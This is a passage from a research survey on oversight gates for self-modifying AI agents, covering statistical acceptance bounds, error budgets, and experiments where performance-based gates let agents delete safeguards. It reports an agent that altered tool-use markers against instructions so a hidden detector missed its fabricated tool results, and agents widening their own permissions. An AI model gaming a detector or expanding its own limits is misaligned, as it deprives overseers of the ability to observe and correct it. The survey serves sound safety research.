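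If the false acceptance rates satisfy δₙ ≤ *c*/*n*^*p* for some *p* > 1, their sum is finite. The bound on *t*ₙ then shrinks like 1/*n*^(*p*β), which also has a finite sum if *p*β > 1. For example, when *p* = 2, setting α = 3 gives *p*β = 4/3. A *p* closer to 1 needs a larger α, and the argument works as long as *C* is finite for some α above *p*/(*p* − 1). In that case, no gate that relies on these features can meet both conditions.

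The argument fails for rates that shrink more slowly, such as δₙ = 1/(*n* ln² *n*). Their sum is finite, but the sum of δₙ^β is infinite for every β below 1, so the bound no longer rules out meeting both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges that the best gate could then meet them in principle. With normally distributed scores it does, because *t*ₙ exceeds δₙ by a factor that grows roughly like exp(√(2 ln *n*)), which eventually outgrows ln² *n*. So a gate based on classification doesn't always have to either accumulate risk or stop accepting updates.

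### A million updates

Scrivens also gives an exact limit for any finite number of updates, including under the slow schedules. With a million updates, a total risk budget of 1, and the same two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the best gate divides the budget equally, so its false acceptance rate is one in a million for each update. It must reject every score less than 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. A safe update clears that threshold with probability 0.000087, so if all million updates are safe, the gate accepts about 87 of them.

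A budget of 1 also allows a lot of risk. If all million updates were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average and have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

Longer deployments help little. The limit is about 33 safe updates out of ten thousand and 87 out of a million. Better evidence helps much more. If the gate can average several independent measurements of each update, the separation grows with the square root of their number:

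| Independent measurements per update | Separation | Most safe updates accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | about 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | about 39,800 |
| 23 | 4.8 | about 517,000 |

Scrivens's limit is therefore severe mainly for a gate that collects a small, fixed amount of evidence on each update. To keep the true acceptance rate at one half while δₙ falls like 1/*n*², the number of measurements only has to grow in proportion to ln *n*. But the measurements have to be independent, and repeating a test that cannot reveal a flaw adds no evidence about it. For example, the student network answered in French only when a prompt contained a female name, so repeated tests on prompts without one would not reveal the flaw.

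Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. None met the two conditions. One fixed classifier accepted 37% of unsafe updates, and another, retrained every 50 steps, soon rejected every update. A run of 500 updates cannot show whether an infinite sum is finite, so these results mostly show that the classifiers were poor. Two gates from safe reinforcement learning made no false acceptances when they could simulate each update fully, but they needed much more computation.

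### Accepting only updates close to a safe one

Scrivens proposes to escape the limit by accepting only updates within a fixed distance of weights already proved safe. Let θ₀ be those weights and *m* their safety margin, for example the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle. Let *L* be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the weights by a distance *x* shifts the robot's path by at most *Lx*. The gate accepts new weights θ if

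‖θ − θ₀‖ < *m*/*L*.

The path then shifts by less than *m*, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle. The false acceptance rate is exactly zero, and the true acceptance rate is positive if the agent's updates are small enough.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, because the bound's assumption of overlap fails here. The gate uses only the distance from θ₀, and no unsafe update is closer than *m*/*L*. The ball is also a classifier, although Scrivens describes the contrast as one between classification and verification. The ball does better because there is a proof that the region it accepts contains no unsafe updates.

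The ball also meets the second condition, though in a rather trivial way. The gate can accept infinitely many updates, but they all stay inside the same ball, where the agent's behaviour cannot change by more than *m*. In one test on the small controller, the agent had used up 95% of the radius after improving its score by 3%.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by training a LoRA adapter with 147,456 parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value. All 50 sampled updates inside the ball were safe, and the true acceptance rate was 0.352.

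The zero false acceptance rate in this test is conditional on *L*, which Scrivens estimated but did not prove. The estimate used 100 random directions and a safety factor of five. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. Where perplexity changes smoothly, even the steepest of 100 random directions would probably show less than a hundredth of the maximum slope, so a factor of five may be far too small. Training also tends to follow steep directions, which random sampling misses.

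The test did not use the formula's radius either. With *m* = 16.31 and *L* = 0.168, the formula gives *m*/*L*, or about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of θ₀. The acceptance rate of 0.352 depends heavily on the size of the proposed updates. Random updates in so many dimensions nearly all have the same length, so by Scrivens's formula for normally distributed updates, shortening them by 1% would raise the rate to almost 1, and lengthening them by 1% would cut it to almost 0.

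Proved constants are available for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but they give much smaller balls than estimated constants do. For the largest controller, the radius falls from 0.024 with the estimated constant to 0.00003 with the proved one. For the 240-parameter controller, all 500 updates in the ball's test fell inside it, but they were about 30 times smaller than the updates the classifiers had to classify. Practically all of those larger updates would have fallen outside the ball and been rejected.

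The guarantee also assumes that the starting network is safe. For the small controller, Scrivens searched 5,000 random initialisations for the one with the largest margin in simulation, and the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Nobody can find a safe language model by searching random initialisations. The operator would have to test the starting network, and if the tests missed a harmful trait, nearby networks would probably have it too.

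If the operator knows only *m* and *L*, the ball is the least restrictive sound rule, because for every point outside it, some system with the same *m* and *L* is unsafe there. The ball may still be tiny compared with the largest safe set. Suppose a network has ten weights and is safe as long as the first stays within 1 of its starting value and the others within 10. The largest safe ball around the start has radius 1 and covers about 2.5 trillionths of the safe region. In the GPT-2 test, 92 of the 100 points sampled outside the ball were safe.

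To go further, the agent can move to a new centre inside the ball, where the operator measures *m* and *L* again. On a language model with 7.6 billion weights, 42 such moves covered 234 times the radius of a single ball without a detected violation. But each move needs a new safety check. If the checks rely on samples, their errors accumulate, and the operator has to limit the total after all.

### Spreading an error budget over many tests

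*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit the total risk of error across repeated tests. The design replaces the proof that a Gödel machine needs with a statistical test of whether the candidate scores higher on average than the current version. Before the *k*th test, the operator assigns it a level αₖ, the largest acceptable probability of passing a candidate that is no better. If the levels sum to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is at most δ.

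The proof adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests, so the tests may influence one another as long as each is valid given everything that happened before it. The gate can ensure this by fixing the candidate before drawing fresh test tasks. The gate must also be in a layer that the agent cannot edit.

One possible choice is α*ₖ* = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which sums to δ. If δ is 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth has a level of 0.045%, so later candidates need stronger evidence. In one simulation with at most 512 observations per test, a real but small improvement passed with probability 29% at a constant 5% level and 4.6% at the level of the tenth test.

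Wu and colleagues also simulated an agent choosing settings for numerical integration. At one of two accuracy targets, a gate that used only a quick screen accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate with an error budget accepted none but needed nearly nine times as many evaluations. A gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level, without an error budget, also accepted none, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate, so the budget's extra protection made no difference at that target.

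The paper also proves a bound related to Scrivens's. If no test result is more than *C* times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that brings no improvement, the expected number of acceptances is at most *C*δ. This corresponds to β = 1 in Hölder's bound, so it covers every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones. For a test with at most 512 two-valued observations, *C* is 2⁵¹², so the agent must eventually stop changing, but the bound is too large to be useful for estimating when. An operator who keeps increasing the number of observations may avoid the limit.

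### Tests that can stop at any time

A gate that checks its results after every task and stops as soon as they look good will accept too many bad edits, because each check is another chance for a bad edit to look good by luck. Anytime-valid tests remove this problem. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each task that the edited agent will beat the current one. If the edit is no improvement, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. A gate that accepts an edit only once the gambler has 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting an edit that is no improvement, however often it checks.

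Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate for harness edits based on a related tool, a range for the average gain that is valid at every sample size at once. The gate runs the agent with and without the edit on the same tasks. The *k*th test gets the level

δ*ₖ* = δ₀/(*Zk* ln²(*k* + 1)),

where δ₀ is the total budget and *Z*, about 3.39, makes the levels sum to exactly δ₀. With 2 in place of *Z*, the gate would overspend its budget by 69%. The thousandth test gets about six times as much as it would under the schedule δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). Scrivens sets slow schedules aside as edge cases, but this one has exactly the form that the impossibility proof doesn't cover.

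An edit can also change the tasks that the agent will face. Suppose an edit makes the agent's answers shorter. Users may then ask more follow-up questions or bring different problems, so a test on the old tasks does not measure how well the edited agent will do on the new ones. To allow for this, Sengupta's gate subtracts a correction from the lower end of the range:

lower end of the range − ε*W*.

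Here *W* measures how far apart the rewards with and without the edit are, and ε measures how strongly that difference shifts future tasks. The gate accepts the edit if the result is at or above a small negative tolerance.

The correction needs a reliable upper limit on ε, but the operator can only estimate this from earlier edits, and the next edit may work quite differently. *W* is also never smaller than the measured average gain, so if ε is 1 or more, no edit can score above zero. Sengupta says it remains open whether the error budget still holds when edits shift their own test distribution and the agent chooses its proposals in response to earlier tests. The operator could try an edit on a few users first, but this exposes those users to it.

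A second difficulty is that small losses can add up, because the tolerance allows each accepted edit to be slightly worse than the version before it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software updates that examined this gradual decline, calling it "bio-creep".

### When average performance is the specification

Gains on the failures that prompted an edit can hide losses elsewhere. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the overall average still rises. Let *Z* now be the current agent's failure rate, *G* the edit's contribution to average reward from tasks the agent used to fail, and *D* the average size of the change on tasks it used to complete. The overall gain is then at least

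*G* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

If the agent fails 40% of the time and *D* is at most 0.05, the edit improves the agent whenever *G* exceeds 0.03. The gate estimates these quantities on fresh tasks and accepts the edit only if the gain stays positive after allowing for sampling error. Over a series of edits, both the guaranteed gains and the error probabilities add up.

This gate eventually stops accepting improvements, because it counts the whole allowed change in *D* as a possible loss. With a failure rate of 10%, an allowed change of 0.05 and combined sampling errors of 0.02, it can't approve any edit once the average reward reaches 0.935 out of 1. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each edit's actual losses and can approve edits above this level. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink, and the worst-case number of evaluations grows at least in inverse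 proportion to the remaining gap. In their experiment, only 2 of 288 generated edits passed the gate, although later tests suggested that 26% to 39% had met the target, depending on how the agent generated them.

### Keeping the agent able to learn

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies whether an agent can still learn reliably after it has modified itself. It uses a standard definition, under which a family of predictors is learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal member with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. A family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, is finite.

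A self-modifying agent can also change the family of predictors. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds exactly when the union of all the families the agent can reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough. A family with one predictor has capacity zero, but an agent that can switch between infinitely many such families may be able to reach predictors that label any set of examples in any way.

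The underlying problem has been called the utility–learning tension. Suppose an agent fits polynomials to its data and may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit. A higher degree never fits the data worse, so an agent rewarded for fit and flexibility can keep raising it. Each edit looks like an improvement, but the capacity grows without limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

Before seeing the validation data, the operator fixes a large family of predictors with capacity at most *K*. The gate accepts an edit only if the agent's new family lies inside the fixed one and the agent's error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the required improvement. With high probability, ε bounds the sampling error of every predictor in the fixed family at once. When this bound holds, the measured errors before and after the edit are each off by at most ε, so the true error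 falls by at least τ.

The gate can therefore test any number of edits on the same validation data without dividing an error budget among them, but it can accept only finitely many. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the fixed family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten edits. This limit means the gate fails Scrivens's second condition, but that isn't necessarily a defect, since an agent near the best possible error has little left to gain.

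The guarantee is hard to use for a large language model because the gate needs about *K*/ε² validation examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If *K* is a billion and ε is 0.05, that is 400 billion examples. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn, because the guarantee covers every possible distribution of data and the agent faces only some of them.

Learning matters for safety because people correct an agent by giving it examples and feedback. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that if the agent's capacity grows too large for the available corrections, it can learn each correction as a special case and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The paper also warns about edits that shrink what an agent can represent, such as its ability to distinguish deception from honesty. A limit on capacity does not prevent these edits, because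 they reduce capacity and so stay within the limit.

### How these guarantees compare with a supervisor's

A supervisor's guarantee is about every sequence of events in its model. The statistical gates mostly make promises about averages:

| Method | Guarantee if its assumptions hold | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around safe weights | Every accepted update is safe in the checked scenarios | Harm in other scenarios |
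| Error budget (Wu and colleagues) | With high probability, every accepted update raises the average score | Rare harm that hardly affects the average |
| Two-part gate (Wang and colleagues) | With high probability, every accepted update lowers the average error | The same, and changes in the data |
| Supervisor | No permitted sequence is unsafe | Events or effects missing from the model |

An agent that leaks a password once in ten thousand tasks may still have the best average score. Testing directly for harm can establish only an upper limit on how often it happens. If 3,000 independent test runs show no harm, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand. The agent could still do harm hundreds of times over a million tasks.

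The supervisor would still be needed even with perfect evidence that an update is safe now, because a later change of model can make the agent unsafe. This happens from (1,S) in the eight-state example. The gate should instead test whether the update keeps the agent in the set X that the algorithm computes.

The two methods can work together. The supervisor can rely on an assumption about each new network, such as "two safeguards are enough", which the gate tests before the network is used. If the error probabilities of all the tests sum to at most 5%, then with probability at least 95% the assumption is true of every network the gate accepts. In that case the supervisor's proof applies, and the agent never enters an unsafe state. The assumption must still be one that a test can establish, and the method gives no protection against networks that bypass the gate, as in the event *w*.

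If a small false acceptance rate is allowed, there may also be no single least restrictive gate. Suppose one gate tests updates on programming tasks and another on customer service, and each has a false acceptance rate of 5%. A gate that accepts whatever either accepts may have a false acceptance rate of 10%, so the argument that gates can be combined into a least restrictive one fails. If the operator knows how the scores of safe and unsafe updates are distributed, there is a gate with the highest true acceptance rate for a given false acceptance rate. But another gate with the same false acceptance rate may accept safe updates that this one rejects.

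## What happened when gates were tried on self-modifying agents?

Most gates that researchers have tried on working agents test how well the agent performs after an edit. The credential experiment shows most clearly what such tests miss. In it, So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules and recorded which safeguards survived.

### Deletions that cause no visible harm

The experiment used two environments. In AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, the agent has notes with login credentials, and in some tasks the note for the app it needs contains another user's credential. In OpsSim, the simulated operations service, the agent deletes stale entries, and its notes sometimes include a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. A fixed program, not a language model, checked each run for harm.

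Each harness starts with four written safeguards. In AppWorld they are:

- an owner label, which names the user each note belongs to;
- a credential check, which lets the agent use a noted credential only if it matches the requester's own;
- an account check after login;
- a general rule against using other people's credentials.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards and did the same in OpsSim. They call a combination protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of runs. Its margin is the smallest number of safeguards that would have to be deleted to leave it unprotected. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full AppWorld harness has a margin of 2, because either the owner label or the credential check alone is enough to protect it.

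In 393 of the loops, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. The gate ran the old and new harnesses on the same batch of tasks, usually 40, of which about four could reveal harm. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

Deletions that left the AppWorld harness protected caused new harm in 1.6% of test runs, while other deletions did so in 42.2%. Four harm tasks would reveal the harm from a deletion of the first kind about 6% of the time. The gate's decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent solves more tasks.

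The simplest gate accepts an edit if the new harness solves more tasks in the batch than the old one. In AppWorld, this gate left five of six harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards at all. Edits passed mostly by luck, since the gate would also have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. The final harnesses solved 35.8% of new harmless tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

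A paired significance test did much better. It counts only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't, and accepts the edit if chance alone would produce such a lead at most 5% of the time. It accepted 4% of the deletions and left none of six harnesses unprotected.

This protection comes from accepting very few edits. An edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points passes the test 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simple gate. A constant 5% level also gives bad edits a new chance to pass in every round. According to projections by So and colleagues, the harness has a 19% chance of losing its protection by round 64 and a 77% chance by round 200. Spreading an error budget over the rounds removes almost all of this risk in AppWorld, but by round 64 even an edit with a real gain of 27.5 points would pass only 4% of the time.

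### When deleting a safeguard really helps

The significance test fails when safeguards interfere with the agent's work. In the version of OpsSim with three steps per job, the full set of safeguards leaves the agent too few steps to finish most jobs, so deleting one can produce a large, real improvement. Across four models, the test left 19 of 30 harnesses unprotected, compared with 28 of 30 for the simple gate. For three of these models, asking an entry's owner before deleting it was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own. The test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove this safeguard from the full set.

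A rough formula describes both cases. Let *g* be the average gain per task from a deletion, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task, *n* the batch size, and

*z* = *g*√*n*/σ.

The simple gate accepts the deletion with probability about Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the significance test accepts it with probability about Φ(*z* − 1.645). If the deletion has no effect, *z* is 0, so the simple gate accepts it about 50% of the time and the test about 5%. If the gain is real, *z* grows with the batch size. For example, if *z* is 1 with 40 tasks, the test accepts the deletion about 26% of the time. With 160 tasks, *z* is 2 and the test accepts it about 64% of the time.

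To check this, So and colleagues gave the agent enough steps for the safeguards to cost nothing, then made the owner fail to answer on some tasks. This gave one safeguard a cost that they could set. The number of harnesses that lost protection under the significance test depended on both the cost and the batch size:

| Harmless tasks lost to the safeguard | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
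|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not run |

The 120-task batches repeated tasks from a smaller pool, and counting each distinct task once would have reversed four of their ten acceptances. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact figures. Collecting more evidence does damage here, although it usually helps when a gate makes too many errors. The gate measures task success more accurately but still doesn't measure what the safeguard is for.

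### Harm audits and the weaker model

A gate can also test for harm directly. The table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The weaker model is Qwen3-30B, which the researchers put into the final harnesses after the loops ended.

| Gate | Harm tests | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Credential misuse under the weaker model | Harmless tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
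| Any gain | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Any gain, no new harm in the batch | about 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Any gain, large harm audit | 120 per harness | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Any gain, safe after any one further deletion | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit kept every harness safe under the model that ran the loops, but in five of its six final harnesses, deleting one more safeguard would have led to harm. The harness that went from 2.5% misuse to 57.5% under the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, had only the credential check left, but that model relies mainly on the owner label. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 1% of runs when the harness kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard, in 22.5% when it kept only the owner label, and in 44.5% when it had no owner label.

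In supervisory control terms, the audit is a next-state check and the change of model is an uncontrollable event like *w*. The set of harnesses safe under the current model is therefore not controllable, and a larger audit only enforces the wrong set more reliably. With a perfect audit, So and colleagues project that the harness would never become unprotected, but that the expected misuse rate under Qwen3-30B would be 34% after 64 rounds.

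How much this matters depends on the new model. When harnesses that were still safe under DeepSeek were run with two stronger models, those that had gone through the other gates misused credentials only 2.5 percentage points more often than those that had gone through the significance test. Strong models also avoided some harms without any written safeguard. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 6 of 240 runs. If a safeguard duplicates what the model already does, no gate can detect its effect until an operator switches to a model that behaves differently.

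### What it costs to keep the safeguards

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first freezes the safety text and lets the agent edit everything else. In four loops with free rewriting, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of harmless tasks, more than under any other gate in those loops. They misused credentials in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B. In the three-step OpsSim, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered task success by about 5 points. But the operator has to know which instruction to freeze, and the harness may then depend on that one safeguard.

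Changes to text that nobody thought of as a safeguard can also cause harm. The researchers used GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times with task success as its only goal. It left the credential rules unchanged each time, but in two of the three attempts it turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. With DeepSeek, the rules still prevented misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one altered template and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 runs with the original harness. Freezing the credential rules alone would not have prevented this misuse.

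The second remedy, the margin-aware gate (fourth row of the table), accepts a change to the safety text only if the new harness would stay safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. In AppWorld, the gate did not reduce task success, but it required 1,228 extra test runs over six loops. In the three-step OpsSim, it kept three safeguards but reduced task success by 35 points.

This gate is close to a supervisor for a model in which an uncontrollable event can disable any one safeguard, once. In that model, the first round of the usual algorithm removes every harness that such a failure would make unsafe, leaving those that are safe now and after any single failure. The margin-aware gate tests whether a harness is safe after a failure but not whether it is safe now, and it tests with samples. A harness with a true harm rate of 10% will pass a thirty-run test about 18% of the time,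 and 4 of the gate's 22 decisions were false acceptances. The gate also tests by removing whole safeguards, without examining their wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, it let the agent weaken the credential check.

A change of model can also disable several safeguards at once, which a rule for single failures doesn't cover. When the researchers ran the removal tests under Qwen3-30B instead, the gate accepted no deletions. Under that model, even the full harness becomes unsafe if it loses the owner label, so no correct supervisor exists for a failure followed by a change of model.

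The researchers wrote down 177 predictions before testing them. Of the 171 they could score, 113 held (66%), 49 failed and 9 held in part. Half of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. The misses included two effects stronger than predicted and two gates that protected less well than predicted, but none of the misses reversed a claim. The experiment covers two environments with one type of harm each, and the researchers planted most of the deletions, so it does not show how often agents in ordinary use lose safeguards this way.

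### Gates that replay earlier work

A gate can also check that an edit doesn't break something that used to work. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure. An outside gate replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected sessions, which had scored well on some measure of performance. The gate keeps the rule if the score that prompted it improves by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

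Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, the rule fixed the failure that had prompted it but made a protected session worse. A gate that only checked whether the failure was gone would have kept all 211. Each test used at most two protected sessions, so the gate probably missed more such conflicts.

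The average task score was higher with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run the agent with every proposed rule accepted, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate. The harness also made runs 1.7 to 7 times slower.

Edits that are good individually can still make an agent worse when combined. In one AppWorld run, the agent's advantage over the version without rules fell from 0.017 in the first quarter to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule that became permanent had passed the gate. A second check replays old cases with all active rules together, but it covers only recorded failures and is triggered only when the score on a case drops by 0.05 or more, so it misses smaller declines spread across many tasks.

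The design has two further gaps for an operator with a safety specification. The scores measure task performance, so the gate would accept a rule that made the agent more dangerous but no less useful. A new rule is also in force while the gate evaluates it, so it can do harm before the gate rejects it. When replay isn't possible, the gate evaluates the rule on the next three sessions, without protected cases to compare. In the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the gate used only this weaker test and rejected nothing.

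Other recent gates differ mainly in which edits they cover and what they test. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests whether a proposed memory helps on the target tasks, whether it survives a deliberate attempt to refute it, and whether it breaks tasks the agent already solved. In *PACE*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) let small models rewrite the code that checks and retries their answers. Their gate requires a gain of more than 0.02 on fresh validation tasks and a cost within budget. Such a gate is useful because one model had replaced a working procedure with one that ran without errors but left out part of the task. But the gate doesn't test for safety, and a required gain of 0.02 would not block the deletion of a safeguard when that raises task success by 50 points, as deleting some safeguards did in OpsSim.

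*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) grades each edit to a model's weights on 500 problems that the model making the edits can't read. It stores each accepted edit separately, so a person can inspect or remove it. Hiding the problems makes it harder to tailor an edit to the test, but the results reveal little about traits that appear only in other situations.

### Accepting only edits that can be undone

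EvoUndo, the gate by Sah and colleagues, requires a recovery procedure with every edit. For example, if the agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, it has to record the 30 first, because the old value can't be worked out from the new one. If there was no limit before, the procedure has to delete the setting instead. Because the correct recovery depends on the state before the edit, the gate tries each edit and its recovery in many simulated states.

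In the test with 600 tasks, 281 of the 478 useful edits could already be undone. With the richer language for recovery procedures, a model repaired 180 of the 197 failures in at most four attempts, without changing the edits. This raised the share of useful edits the gate could accept from 59% to 96%.

Using more simulated states made the gate stricter. On 300 new tasks, using 20 states during development instead of 2 reduced false acceptances from 16.8% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks for which the gate accepted a good recovery procedure from 49.7% to 35%. For edits to event listeners, the stricter gate accepted none of 50 procedures, although 32 met the standard on a larger hidden test.

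In a test that undid one edit and kept other changes, saved snapshots did better than EvoUndo's written recovery procedures. When the other changes affected different parts of the harness, snapshots recovered 300 of 300 tasks and EvoUndo recovered 243. When they affected the same part, snapshots recovered 159 and EvoUndo recovered 131. An operator who can save the relevant state should probably do that.

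Neither method covers outside services or irreversible effects. Being able to undo an edit also doesn't make the edit safe while it is in place. The gate would let an agent delete every safeguard if the agent could restore them all. This is closer to the nonblocking requirement, with the earlier harness as the state that must remain reachable.

### Limiting what an agent can propose

Some gates are simpler because the agent can't express most dangerous edits. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a runtime whose self-improvement step could at first propose only changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category of action. That step has no way to name the code that judges its proposals. A fixed procedure determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. Stricter changes can take effect automatically after passing the tests,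 but looser ones always need a person's approval. The agent must also predict the effect of its proposal, and the gate rejects the proposal if the measured effect differs from the prediction.

In the demonstration, the agent lowered the risk score at which the system notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59, and the gate accepted the change automatically. A separate program checked all 291 states of a small formal model and found none in which an action could take place without permission. To show that the checker could detect faults, Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models, and it found the fault in each.

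A later version also lets the agent improve its abilities. Its gate requires verified accuracy to increase, and a check of 72 possible inputs confirmed that the gate's logic follows its rules. A small model improved from 20% to 70% on held-out questions, and the gate rejected an edit that only made the model more confident. The formal models leave out the learned parts, including the component that assigns risk scores. All the results come from Soni's own tests.

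Automatically approving only the changes that make the policy stricter is safe if stricter policies are safer, but it is far from least restrictive. In the eight-state example, the agent could add safeguards freely but would need a person's approval for every deletion, even though the least restrictive supervisor permits the first one. Without a person to loosen it, the policy could also become so strict that the agent can't finish its work.

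Telling an agent not to expand its own permissions is a weaker limit than checking every write to its configuration. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) compares the two. Some requests led models to widen their own permissions, and rephrasing a request was enough to get around one prohibition.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate on an agent that ran for 161 days and could rewrite its own core code. Several language models had to review each change first. The system compares each change before and after the review so that the agent can't swap in different code in between. The reviewers considered 1,522 attempted self-edits, and recently blocked 63.5%. Without independent verdicts on those edits, nobody can tell how many blocked edits were harmless or how many accepted ones were harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers may share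 the agent's blind spots. Operators can also choose a mode that skips the review of how a change fits the rest of the code.

### An edit that disabled its own detector

In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to fix a fault in which the model writes that it has used a tool, and even makes up the result, without using it. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool actually ran, so any markers in the model's own text had to be imitations. A hidden detector searched that text for them.

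The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2 after a series of improvements. Another version scored a perfect 2 after two edits, although the model still made up tool results. It had replaced the markers with a different format, against its instructions, so the detector no longer recognised the made-up results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the code.

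The gate offered little protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every new version that compiles and can still edit code, and uses scores mainly to choose which versions to develop further. In this experiment it ran each version on only three tasks, but more tasks would not have helped because the edit had removed the evidence the detector needed.

An edit can therefore remove an oversight layer's ability to observe events as well as its ability to refuse them. The modeller can handle both cases by including in the state whether such an edit has happened. But the simplest protection is to have a fixed runtime outside the agent's code record tool use.

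### Does any gate compute the least restrictive rule?

None of these gates computes a maximally permissive rule for self-modification. Gu and Zhu's harness computes one for tool calls. Soni's checker examines every state of a formal model, but only to verify a design a person has already chosen. The other gates test proposals one at a time, without a model of what could happen next.

The published measurements from the credential experiment are enough to build such a model. So and colleagues report harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards under both DeepSeek and Qwen3-30B, which gives 32 states. Deletions are controllable, but the change of model is not. Under DeepSeek, 12 combinations meet the 5% limit. Under Qwen3-30B, only four do on the one set of tasks with published figures for every combination: all four safeguards together, and the owner label with any two of the other three.

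The algorithm's first round removes the eight combinations that are safe only under DeepSeek, and the second removes nothing. The least restrictive supervisor therefore lets the agent delete any one safeguard except the owner label, then blocks any further deletion.

An exact version of the margin-aware gate would also allow four combinations, including three of the same ones. For Qwen3-30B, it would be too loose in permitting the owner label with the credential check, which led to misuse in 13.3% of runs, and too strict in refusing the owner label with the account check and the general rule, which led to no misuse. Requiring a margin is still a reasonable substitute when nobody knows what the next model will be.

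These figures come from only 30 runs of each combination with Qwen3-30B. A combination with no harm in 30 independent runs could still have a true rate of up to 9.5%, nearly twice the limit. On another set of tasks, misuse occurred in only 2.5% of runs with the owner label and the credential check. The algorithm is exact, but an operator would need many more runs before relying on its answer.

The answer also depends on which models the provider might use. Under Qwen3-8B, a still weaker model, the agent misused credentials in 20% of runs even with all four safeguards. If the provider could switch to that model and the operator couldn't prevent it, no gate on edits would be enough. The operator would have to control which model is used. Razzhigaev and colleagues partly do this by treating the choice of model as an audited configuration change, but that cannot stop a provider from altering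 a model while keeping its name.

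## Is the least restrictive rule the one an oversight layer should use?

The least restrictive supervisor already prevents every unsafe sequence in the model, so a rule that refuses more edits gives up useful changes without adding any safety within the model. In the eight-state example, a total freeze keeps the agent out of the unsafe states, but so does the supervisor that lets the agent work with two safeguards, so an operator would need a reason from outside the model to prefer the freeze.

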